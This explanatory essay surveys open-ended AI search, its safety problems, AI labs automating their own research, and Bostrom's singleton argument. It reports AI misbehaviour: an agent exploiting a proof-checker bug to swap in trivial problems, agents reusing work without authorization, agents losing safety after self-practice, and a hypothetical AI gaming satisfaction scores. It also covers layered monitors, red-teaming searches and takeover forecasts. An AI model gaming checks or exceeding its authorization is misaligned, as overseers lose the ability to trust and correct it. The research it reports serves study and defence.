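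The long chain of theta lifts is the best candidate for a new concept. Theta lifts are old, but Cao and Yang allow that giving an existing idea a new and lasting use can count as creating a concept. Whether the chain qualifies will depend on what mathematicians and AI systems do with it next. Rubinstein has confirmed a shortened version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, though the reduction may only mean that the first version was needlessly long. Later proofs of different theorems that import the same definitions would be stronger evidence of a new concept.

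Genewein and colleagues call nearly the same gap the "abstraction barrier". They ask what a modern model could achieve if its training text stopped before Newton, and think it very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a similar test using the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. Neither test requires a new famous problem, and both would reveal more about whether models can invent concepts than another proof in a field whose concepts are already in the training data. It would be difficult to find enough old text to train a capable model while keeping later ideas out.

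### The verifier gap

The "verifier gap" is the difficulty of judging an idea when no existing test can measure its value. Cao and Yang distinguish this from having a test that is slow, such as a clinical trial. A new concept may prove useful only for questions that nobody can ask until the concept exists. They had already observed that AI discovery advanced fastest where checking is automatic and takes little effort, so their account would lead us to expect a series of proofs in Lean.

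Even in mathematics, Lean can confirm only that a proof matches a formal statement. People had to make sure that the statement expressed what Riemann meant. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. A checker can also have faults. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and others in which agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly, although some other agents tried to report it and organized a boycott.

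Claude showed some judgment of its own in August. After failing to prove the hypothesis, it recognized that a by-product was valuable, offered to write a paper about it and recommended that a human number theorist check the findings. This was a modest step because the by-product could be judged by an existing standard, the share of zeros on the line, which mathematicians had long used to measure progress.

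People don't have a reliable way to judge new concepts in advance either. Cao and Yang say that science progresses anyway because many researchers follow their curiosity, and the community finds out later which ideas were useful. They suggest that AI might need populations of explorers that keep concepts that seem useless. POET and the Darwin Gödel Machine already do something similar on a small scale with their archives, and a system that can produce hundreds of theorems at once would have plenty to keep. The gap may therefore come as much from not keeping concepts long enough as from a lack of intelligence.

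## Why open-ended systems are hard to predict and direct

An archive of ideas that nobody can judge yet may contain something dangerous as well as the next important concept. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between creativity and control. People turn to open-ended search when they can't say in advance what the best result would look like. For the same reason, they can't fully specify which results are acceptable, and they can't test a result before the search produces it.

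Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything, so their discoveries may include new weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other. Dangerous knowledge spreads less easily there, but the restrictions may also keep anyone from developing the technology. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the right balance, and they offer "few confident recommendations" for AI.

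### No single objective to correct

A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might learn to puncture its bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly. Its designer could then reward clean floors instead and retrain it.

An open-ended search has no equivalent line to edit. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the designer wants, what the algorithm selects for, and what the resulting agents pursue. The vacuum cleaner's reward is a direct attempt to express what the designer wants, whereas the selection rules of an open-ended search are only a guess about which conditions will lead to something valuable. Evolution, for example, produced human intelligence by selecting for survival and reproduction. The agents' aims can also differ from what the rules select for. Hunger helped our ancestors survive, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity than of starvation.

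Attempts to steer living things have had mixed results. An effort to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were meant to solve. But breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. They could see tameness and select for it in every generation, whereas nobody could control the toads after their release. This suggests people can steer such a process if they keep choosing among its products, as Picbreeder's visitors did, but only for traits they can recognize.

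In the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that open-ended search would need much the same safety work as powerful agents trained by reinforcement learning. Shah expected the problems to be harder but not different in kind. The punctured bag and human overeating support this view, since both come from a gap between what was selected for and what resulted. The extra difficulty could still be large. After changing the vacuum cleaner's reward, the designer can check whether the robot still punctures its bag. Changing a rule in an open-ended search may produce different agents with different faults, and the designer can't tell from a single run whether the new rule or chance was responsible.

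Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing how predictable an open-ended search is by stopping it partway, continuing several copies with different random numbers, and measuring how far the outcomes diverge. If the copies produced similar agents, a trial run could warn designers about what the real run might produce.

The paper also suggests that agents *should* sometimes outgrow the incentives that produced them. People use reason, which evolved because it aided survival, to pursue justice, love and learning at the expense of having more children. But people who approve of this are judging their own departure from evolution's incentives, whereas an AI's designers would be judging the agent's departure from theirs, and might find its new aims appalling. Ecoffet and colleagues note that if objective moral truths exist, capable agents might reason their way to the same ones we do. Philosophers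 dispute whether such truths exist, and an agent could understand them without caring about them.

Designers can correct even less if a system revises its own tests of success. Cao and Yang think open-ended intelligence requires such revision, but warn that it would also make the system difficult to constrain.

### Harmful discoveries among useful ones

Sheth and colleagues imagine a system that makes increasingly novel scientific discoveries, one of which is the recipe for a dangerous virus. Under the formal definition of open-endedness, an observer who stops learning will always face a later artifact that seems less likely than the earlier ones. Sheth and colleagues conclude that the safety of future artifacts is hard to anticipate.

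That conclusion needs another premise, because an observer who can't predict an artifact may still be able to predict the property that matters. Hardly anyone expected AlphaGo's 37th move, but observers could be sure it would be legal because the program could only make legal moves. The argument is stronger when no program can check the property, such as whether a new molecule will harm people.

Hughes and colleagues say the danger grows when a system acts on its discoveries immediately. A person can refuse an experiment that a system only proposes, but a system that learns by acting in the real world has to avoid harmful options without trying them. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest practising this on a small scale, with a search that finds as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall.

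Sheth and colleagues would also limit how far each exploration can move from what is already familiar. This makes each step easier to check, but many small steps can still add up to a large change. POET's walkers learned to cross wide gaps because the program kept widening narrow ones. A limit measured from the starting point would prevent this, but it would also rule out the distant discoveries that make open-ended search attractive.

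A product that works as intended can also cause harm. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that write software tools and save them for later tasks. Agents built on leading models of the time created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. For example, a tool that was harmless in its original task could expose private data in another. Checking a tool when it is created might not catch this, because the harm depends on a use that nobody has thought of yet.

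### Products that outgrow human understanding

Hughes and colleagues argue that people can't supervise an open-ended system unless they at least partly understand why its new artifacts matter. By their definition, a system that people can no longer learn from stops being open-ended for them, and it may also be unsafe. It could still go on producing and using things that nobody understood.

People can sometimes trust a system's output before they understand it. They could trust a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, because mathematicians have a short, exact statement of what the proof must establish. Nobody has a comparable statement of what would make a new economic policy safe, so a reviewer would have to understand much of the policy itself.

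Hughes and colleagues consider one remedy, automated interpretability, which uses AI to explain the inner workings of other AI systems. They call it a sizeable challenge to make the explanations keep pace with everything an open-ended system would produce. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that a search might also produce new kinds of neural network, which existing methods might not be able to explain. They compare explaining such networks to reverse-engineering the human brain, which neuroscientists have not managed.

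Hughes and colleagues also suggest building systems partly to teach people. Such a system would have to point out unexpected and important artifacts, since people could not inspect everything. Otherwise it might drift into producing obscure theorems or useless proteins without anyone noticing. Sheth and colleagues propose a "complexity budget" that would hold back artifacts too complicated for people to evaluate. This would keep people involved but slow discovery to roughly the speed at which they learn.

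### Safety tests that go stale

Developers usually test a model before release and assume the results still apply afterwards. Shao and colleagues tested that assumption on a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder. The agent worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and saved summaries of strategies from its attempts. Nobody changed the model's parameters or tried to corrupt those summaries.

Before this practice, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code in a standard safety test. With the saved strategies, it refused 54.4%. It produced harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%, so it often failed to produce harmful code even when it did not refuse. The agent practised on a fixed benchmark, so it was far from fully open-ended, yet three rounds were enough to make the first test result badly misleading.

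Shao and colleagues found a similar decline in safety when models trained on tasks they had set themselves. In one experiment, safety fell gradually over 200 training steps, with tests every 10 steps. The researchers also gave agents memories of which actions had earned good feedback. One agent told a person who had been shot to stay calm and breathe deeply, because reassurance had worked before. In more than 60% of 40 such cases, the leading models chose actions that fitted past success but harmed somebody's interests. The researchers wrote the cases to bring out this problem, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

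Testing every update helps only if the tests predict later behaviour. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), the checks that agents used to choose updates agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. A stricter standard for accepting updates let through fewer that made things worse, but it did not make the checks more accurate. It could also make an agent keep an obsolete rule. Systems that use a test to guide their improvement may also learn to pass it without having the quality it is supposed to measure.

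Testing each component separately can miss failures that arise when the components interact. Sheth and colleagues describe agents that don't want to do harm but whose incentives push them into a situation where each has to. Hughes and colleagues raise the possibility that two systems, each open-ended alone, could interact in a way that stops both from producing anything new. Society would then lose the systems' help in responding to new problems.

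Laws can also become outdated, so Hughes and colleagues want governments to be ready to change them quickly once new artifacts appear. A government that acts early knows little about an artifact's effects, but if it waits, a harmful artifact may become too entrenched to remove.

### Proposed safeguards and how far researchers have tried them

Hughes and colleagues call solutions to these problems minimum specifications for any open-ended system worth building. They also want safety measures that become stronger as new failures occur. Sheth and colleagues go into more detail in a paper that first appeared in 2025 as *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*. The 2026 ICML version has a more demanding title, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*.

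They recommend several layers of oversight. A monitor that uses little compute would check every artifact and pass suspicious ones to monitors that use more. People would set the standards. One monitor might itself be open-ended so it could adapt along with the system. Fixed rules would exclude some actions, and risky experiments would take place in simulation. Developers would repeat alignment training and safety tests throughout a system's life, and governments would require audits of sufficiently capable systems. The later version also recommends stopping a dangerous run early, whereas developers of ordinary AI can often go back to an earlier version or retrain.

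Sheth and colleagues expect these measures to involve a trade-off they call an "impossible triangle", in which a system can't have speed, novelty and safety all at once. A drug-discovery system might need to work slowly so that people can validate its results, while a system for making art could take more risks. The triangle is a plausible rule of thumb, but they don't derive or measure it, and better monitors could ease the trade-off. They also acknowledge the objection that heavy restrictions would be premature while open-ended systems are too weak to do great harm.

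Researchers have tried parts of this programme, and already confine self-modifying agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine to isolated computing environments. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports controlled experiments on agents that reuse earlier work, including a comparison of different eligibility rules for the same archive. Agents sometimes reused work in unauthorized ways, even though their instructions required them to respect authorization and nobody had tampered with their memory. Whether the failure stayed active then depended on which later versions were selected. An archive can therefore preserve safety failures as well as useful stepping stones.

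There is much less evidence on repair. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found that most of the work concerns what enters an agent's memory, when the agent uses it, and how to contain the immediate damage. Few studies repaired later versions that had inherited a fault, or retested an agent after it resumed learning. Such studies are harder than studies of attacks because a repair has to work everywhere the fault may have spread, while one successful attack is enough to prove that a weakness exists.

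### Open-ended search as a safety tool

The same kind of search can also find failures before users do. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one foundation model invent tasks to probe another model or a copy of itself. The method revealed thousands of capabilities and some surprising failures, and people largely agreed with its automatic scoring. This method helps because a fixed test covers only what its designers thought of. *CART* (2026) found that tests that adapt to a model's responses usually expose more failures than replaying a fixed set.

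Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to AI agents in *OpenART Arena*. They built more than 10,000 scenarios in 50 subject areas, and a typical scenario required 97 uses of software tools. They then used a search to alter the agents' surroundings while keeping the task and the definition of unsafe behaviour fixed. Across 75 combinations of agent and model, the search produced unsafe behaviour in 85.0% of attempts. Its advantage over a search that changed only the instructions was 1.8–2.7% in simple settings and 17.2–17.6% in the most complex ones. The extra freedom to explore therefore helped most in the settings where a human tester would find it hardest to list what could go wrong.

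The 85.0% measures what a determined search can provoke, not how often agents misbehave in normal work. The search depended on people deciding beforehand what counted as unsafe. They could do this for familiar office and computing tasks, and a human audit found 99.3% of the sampled scoring programs correct. For an invention with unfamiliar effects, perhaps nobody would know what the scoring program should check for.

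## AI laboratories automating their own research, and whether one could pull ahead

AI now does other research jobs besides searching for failures. The companies that develop the most capable models also use AI for much of the work on the next ones. If this leads to recursive self-improvement, every company might benefit about equally, or one might get so far ahead that the others can't catch up.

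### Good's intelligence explosion and the 2008 debate

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the intellectual abilities of any person. Designing machines is one of those abilities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He was comparing machines with people, so his argument leaves open whether one machine would pull ahead of the others. If ten companies built ultraintelligent machines in the same month, for example, an intelligence explosion might not produce a single winner.

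In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected a single project to go from unremarkable to superhuman in perhaps weeks or hours. He reasoned that people can improve their tools and knowledge but can't redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could also rewrite the system that makes the improvements. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission triggers slightly less than one more on average but grows rapidly if it triggers slightly more than one. The first project to cross the equivalent threshold in AI might be far ahead by the time a slightly slower rival reached it.

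Hanson agreed that growth could become much faster. The world economy had doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every fifteen years under industry, and another jump of that size could cut the doubling time to weeks or months. But he expected the whole economy to speed up, because progress usually comes from many small innovations that people sell, copy and combine.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose laboratory invented the mouse. Engelbart hoped that better computer tools would help his team build even better ones. The tools were excellent, but they spread to other companies, and his laboratory never dominated the industry. Yudkowsky replied that the feedback loop was too weak because the tools sped up only a small part of the work and the same human brains did the rest.

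The two disagreed mainly about how much of its own improvement an AI would carry out, and how much of the gain its owner could keep. AI companies now publish some evidence on the first question. The answer to the second depends on how closely the owner's rivals follow.

### A three-month lead under different kinds of growth

Suppose a follower reaches each level of capability exactly three months after the leader. Let A be the leader's capability, for instance the amount of research its AI can do in a day.

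If A doubles every six months, a three-month lead is half a doubling, so the leader is always √2, or about 1.41, times as capable as the follower. This assumes A keeps growing at the same percentage rate however capable the AI becomes.

If better AI also speeds up its own improvement, the percentage rate rises. In the simplest version it is proportional to A, so an AI that is twice as capable improves at twice the rate. The result is hyperbolic growth, A = 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a date at which the formula gives infinity. Genewein and colleagues trace the application of this idea to AI back to Ray Solomonoff in 1985. With time in months, the leader's advantage is

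A(t) / A(t − 3) = (T − t + 3) / (T − t) = 1 + 3/(T − t).

A year before T, the ratio is 1.25. It rises to 1.5 at six months, 2 at three months and 4 at one month. The follower still passes every milestone three months after the leader, but the leader makes more and more progress in those three months. To keep the ratio at 1.25, the follower would have to cut its delay to about one week by one month before T.

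No real quantity reaches infinity, so the formula can describe only part of the path. Genewein and colleagues expect growth in any finite system to slow long before T and form an S-shaped curve, though nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for automated AI research. Progress could slow because experiments need chips and electricity, and because the easiest discoveries usually come first. Tasks that AI can't do would also make up a growing share of the remaining work. If AI did four fifths of the work instantly and people did the last fifth at their usual speed, research would go only five times as fast.

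If progress follows an S-curve, the leader's relative advantage shrinks as growth slows. Suppose two laboratories follow the same logistic curve three months apart, with capability at first doubling every six months. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's starts near 1.41, falls to 1.21 when the leader reaches half the maximum, and is 1.08 a year later.

All three cases assume that the follower has similar resources, learns nothing from the leader and suffers no interference. The delay would be shorter if the follower copied the leader, and could be longer if the leader had more chips or used its advantage against its rivals.

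### How much research AI does at Anthropic and OpenAI

Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press article, reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, up from below 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. The figure doesn't measure how important the tasks are or how much sooner the next model will be ready.

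Claude's share of Anthropic's code is higher but even harder to interpret, because a company can produce much more code without making more discoveries. The share was 80% in the middle of the year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and above 90% in September, according to Anthropic's October securities filing. Another Anthropic experiment came closer to testing research ability by asking Claude to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

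OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organization. The company also announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

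By November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without help, twice the share in March. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the coding tasks involved in running models for users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The tasks that agents fail can hold up the whole project. The success rates also depend on what researchers delegate. If researchers give agents harder tasks, the rates could fall while the agents become more useful.

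Staff impressions are weaker evidence. In an earlier experiment by the nonprofit evaluator METR, software developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them 19% slower (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The models are much better now, but people may still misjudge how AI affects their speed. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report partly for relying on a small staff survey with coarse questions.

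### From faster work to faster progress

METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

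The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain.

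Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that a lot of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The doubling is still the best available estimate of acceleration at a leading company, but it is very uncertain and covers only that company.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of overall progress would mean a far larger change in research work. Her calculation has three steps.

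1. Progress comes from better methods as well as from more computation. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast. They would have to improve three times as fast if they had provided half of earlier progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they had provided two thirds. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which gives a factor of 4 to 9.
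3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing. Cotra's rough estimate for today is 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. This agreement is weak evidence, because people have judged such effects badly before. The calculation also depends heavily on its second step, because if labour played a smaller role, the boost would have to be much larger.

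The third step makes a runaway less likely. If ideas become harder to find fast enough, AI has to keep improving just to maintain the new rate of progress, so growth would be exponential with a shorter doubling time. In the earlier example, if the doubling time fell from six months to three, a three-month lead would put a laboratory ahead by a constant factor of 2 instead of 1.41.

If growth is hyperbolic, the growth rate is 1/(T − t), so a doubling of the rate over the past year would put T one year away. This agrees with Cotra's remark that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But a rise of 1.3 times would put T more than three years away, and a threefold rise would put it only six months away. METR's range is therefore too wide to date T even if growth is hyperbolic, and one year of faster progress can't show whether it is.

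The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, took METR's estimate as strong evidence. The group predicts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August its forecasts had barely changed, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that METR's figures, if correct, put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

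Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who once doubted that one project would pull far ahead of the others, now warns of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz presents this forecast and the AI Futures Project's as reactions to METR's work, so they do not independently confirm it. Both forecasts also concern the speed of AI progress more than which company will be ahead.

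### How closely rivals follow

If Anthropic alone had sped up, it would have made two years of progress in the past year while its rivals made one. Yet other companies remain close to the front, at least with their public models. On the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to Mowshowitz's November reviews. On a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra scored 100%. So the ranking can depend on the test setup, which would be unlikely if either company were far ahead.

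Models with downloadable weights, which anyone can run and modify, are not far behind either. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, by about six. The gap depends on the task. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

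Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a customer who waits three months pays roughly half as much for the same performance. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that no other transformative technology has become cheaper so fast. Falling prices help followers afford what leaders could do earlier, but don't bring them level with the leaders. Genewein and colleagues note that cheap older models may not be enough in adversarial work such as cyber-defence, where each side needs the best available.

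These comparisons leave out models that companies use internally but have not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the published data on Anthropic's public models can be read as one sudden jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the continuing acceleration appears only when internal models are included. If an open-weight model is three months behind the best public model, and the developer of that public model is using an internal one that is two months further ahead, the real gap is five months. The real gap could widen while the public gap stayed the same if the leader waited longer before each release.

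Internal know-how can spread without a release. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests it thinks competitors would benefit from that information. Employees also take experience with them when they leave. Hanson expected this kind of leakage, although secrecy could delay it. The 2026 evidence also gives Yudkowsky some support, since AI now does a substantial part of the work of improving AI. But this is happening at several large companies with enormous computing budgets rather than in a small project working alone.

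### Companies founded to build self-improving AI

Some researchers have left established laboratories for new companies devoted to automating AI research. *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026) reports that these companies are all betting on recursive self-improvement as the fastest route to superintelligence. It also reports that four prominent researchers left Google in August to automate the scientific method. Established companies have similar aims. Demis Hassabis told Axios that Google was exploring whether models could keep learning after training ends (*Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, 2026).

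Der Spiegel (2026) describes open-ended algorithms as the method researchers are using to develop self-improving AI, and quotes Jeff Clune, whose work includes POET and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

One of the new companies, Recursive, has raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Its chief executive, Richard Socher, gave three reasons for not fearing a runaway (Nick Lichtenberg, *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*, 2026).

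The first reason is that self-improvement needs resources. Even a robot factory that builds robots needs materials, and an AI needs computing power. Socher adds that people at Recursive define the rewards and environments in which the AI improves. The need for resources is a good argument against unlimited growth, but it doesn't rule out a large increase in what existing chips can do. Human control over rewards is less reassuring, because a system can satisfy a reward in ways its designers did not intend.

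Socher's second reason is that a company that spent billions on a badly misaligned AI would turn it off, because customers would not want it. In his example, an AI told to raise customer-satisfaction scores might create a million bots to give five-star ratings or, if told to use only real customers, give each of them a $1,000 gift certificate. A company would soon notice either scheme, but it might take much longer to notice a subtle fault in a model that only its own researchers used. Lichtenberg points out that the argument also assumes the AI can be turned off.

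Socher's third reason is that a pause for everyone would keep the current leaders in front, and that other countries would not stop until they were ahead. In the growth model, pausing both companies would preserve the leader's advantage, but under hyperbolic growth, continuing would increase it. None of the three reasons rules out one company pulling ahead of the others, since a company can do so without losing control of its AI.

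Another start-up, Mirendil, wants to prevent that kind of concentration. Two of its founders left Anthropic in January, and the company is valued at $1 billion. It plans to build self-improving AI for open-source developers so that independent laboratories can do frontier research (Wright, 2026, *Don't Be Afraid of Self-Improving AI, Says a16z-Backed Startup Mirendil*). This could help laboratories that are behind keep up if the tools are nearly as good as those the leading companies use internally. But the software would not give a small laboratory the computing power to run as many experiments as the leaders.

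Even the basic facts about these efforts are hard to get. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, October 2026, Time) covers a report that offered a rare look at how AI companies are trying to build self-improving systems while warning of the dangers.

### What would show a lead widening

A laboratory's lead is better measured by dividing the gap in months by the doubling time, because a gap that stays the same in months can mean a constant lead or a growing one. The lead widens when the doubling time shrinks proportionally faster than the gap.

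To find the real gap, evaluators would need to give the same tests to the best internal models of several companies on the same date. The tests would have to be hard enough to separate the models, but METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A longer delay between a company's first internal use of a model and its release would suggest that public comparisons were becoming less reliable.

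A second sign would be faster acceleration at one company than at the others. METR's estimate of acceleration fell from 1.9 for Anthropic alone to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. If this difference reflected a real gap in pace, Anthropic would be gaining on the field each year by about half a year of progress at the old rate. But METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Similar assessments inside OpenAI and Google could help show which explanation is right.

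One company could also gain an advantage as computing power becomes more important. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a form of full self-improvement in which only computing power limits the pace. If AI could do all the research, a company with twice as many chips could run about twice as many experiments, and a rival could not make up the difference by hiring better scientists. A rising share of the world's AI chips in one company's research programme would then be an early warning that it was pulling ahead, particularly if rivals were also taking longer to reproduce its methods.

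## Bostrom's case for a singleton and the benefits claimed for one superior system

Bostrom saw a possible benefit, as well as a danger, in a laboratory pulling so far ahead that nobody could check it. "What is a Singleton?" argues that a single authority at the top of the world order could, if it was good, solve problems that independent states can't. Bostrom doesn't argue that this authority should be an AI, but other writers have proposed AIs for the role.

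### The four problems

**Arms races.** New weapons could cause enormous destruction or even human extinction. Arms races are also expensive when they don't end in war.

**A race to colonize space.** Bostrom relies here on a model by Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998), colonists have varied values, nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed star systems, and whoever reaches a system first keeps it. Colonists who stop to build a lasting civilization fall behind. At the leading edge, each colony launches many ships, and on average only one survives to found another colony. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the "easy kindling" but leaves resources that can't support fast growth mostly untouched, so the race wastes less than Bostrom's summary suggests. The result also depends on how colonists travel. *Space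 races* points out that short hops between stars give selection many generations to work on, whereas long-range settlement would take few generations and limited resources.

**Extreme inequality.** One state, group or person might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the resources. Because the winner might become a singleton, Bostrom proposes creating a fairer singleton first. This argument works only if somebody is likely to gain such a lead.

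**Harmful evolutionary pressures.** Competition can push the world in a direction almost nobody would choose. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the rise of farming as an example. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Digital minds that can copy and modify themselves might evolve much faster. They might become ever more devoted to work. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might lose consciousness if it didn't help them compete. A singleton could change which traits succeed, for instance by limiting how many copies a mind may make.

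### Why two rivals arm when neither wants to

Suppose two states each decide whether to build a new weapon. The table gives illustrative scores, with A's first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by arming than by holding back (4 instead of 3 if B holds back, 1 instead of 0 if B arms). The same is true for B, so both arm and score 1 each, when they could have scored 3 each by holding back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each gains a point by breaking the promise.

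An authority above both states can change the scores. If it takes 2 points from any state that arms, a state facing a peaceful rival gets 2 for arming and 3 for not arming. Facing an armed rival, it gets −1 for arming and 0 for not arming. Both states therefore hold back, and the authority never has to impose the penalty.

Any reliable penalty of more than 1 point would work, and it does not have to come from a ruler. If the states face the same choice repeatedly, each can threaten to arm forever once the other does. A state that breaks the agreement then gains 1 point immediately but loses 2 points in every later round, so holding back is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is above one in three.

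The threat of retaliation does not deter a state that can gain a decisive strategic advantage in a single round, because it would then have nothing to fear from the loser. The threat also fails if neither side can see what the other is building. Both conditions could hold for secret work on self-improving AI, so Bostrom's argument is stronger for an AI race than for most past arms races.

### What could go wrong

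Bostrom worries mainly that the singleton might be bad. States can turn bad too, but "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". At present, a state with a ruinous economic system faces rivals that may overtake it or intervene. Its people can emigrate, foreign technology reaches it eventually, and more successful societies give its reformers a model. None of these checks would work against a bad singleton. A good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, but that safeguard depends on the singleton being good.

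Creating a singleton is also risky. A nation that tried to impose one by force while others could still resist could start the kind of war the singleton was meant to prevent. Bostrom adds that trying to stop one from forming can be dangerous too. Some kinds of singleton would need extra layers of bureaucracy, whose drawbacks might outweigh the benefits of coordination.

These risks are especially serious because a singleton might last forever if surveillance and mind control let it suppress every internal challenge. Nobody could renegotiate the terms of a permanent dictatorship, as states can with a failed treaty. Even a small chance of a bad singleton could therefore outweigh large gains from coordination, and Bostrom doesn't estimate the chance or the gains.

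### Why Bostrom expects a singleton

Bostrom thinks it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He gives several reasons:

- People have organized themselves on ever larger scales, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international institutions.
- Surveillance, reliable lie detection, better communications and AI could make central control easier, though cryptography could make it harder.
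- A breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could give one party a decisive lead.
- Support for a singleton could grow as the four problems become more obvious, especially after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war.

The historical trend is weaker evidence than it looks. Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that a world government lasting a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time life on Earth has left.

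A country may also need more than a repeat of past accelerations in economic growth to gain a decisive lead. According to Assadi, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar acceleration might raise a country's share from 15% to 95%. But if a country with 15% outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did, it would reach only about 76%. Weaker states with nuclear weapons could still resist it.

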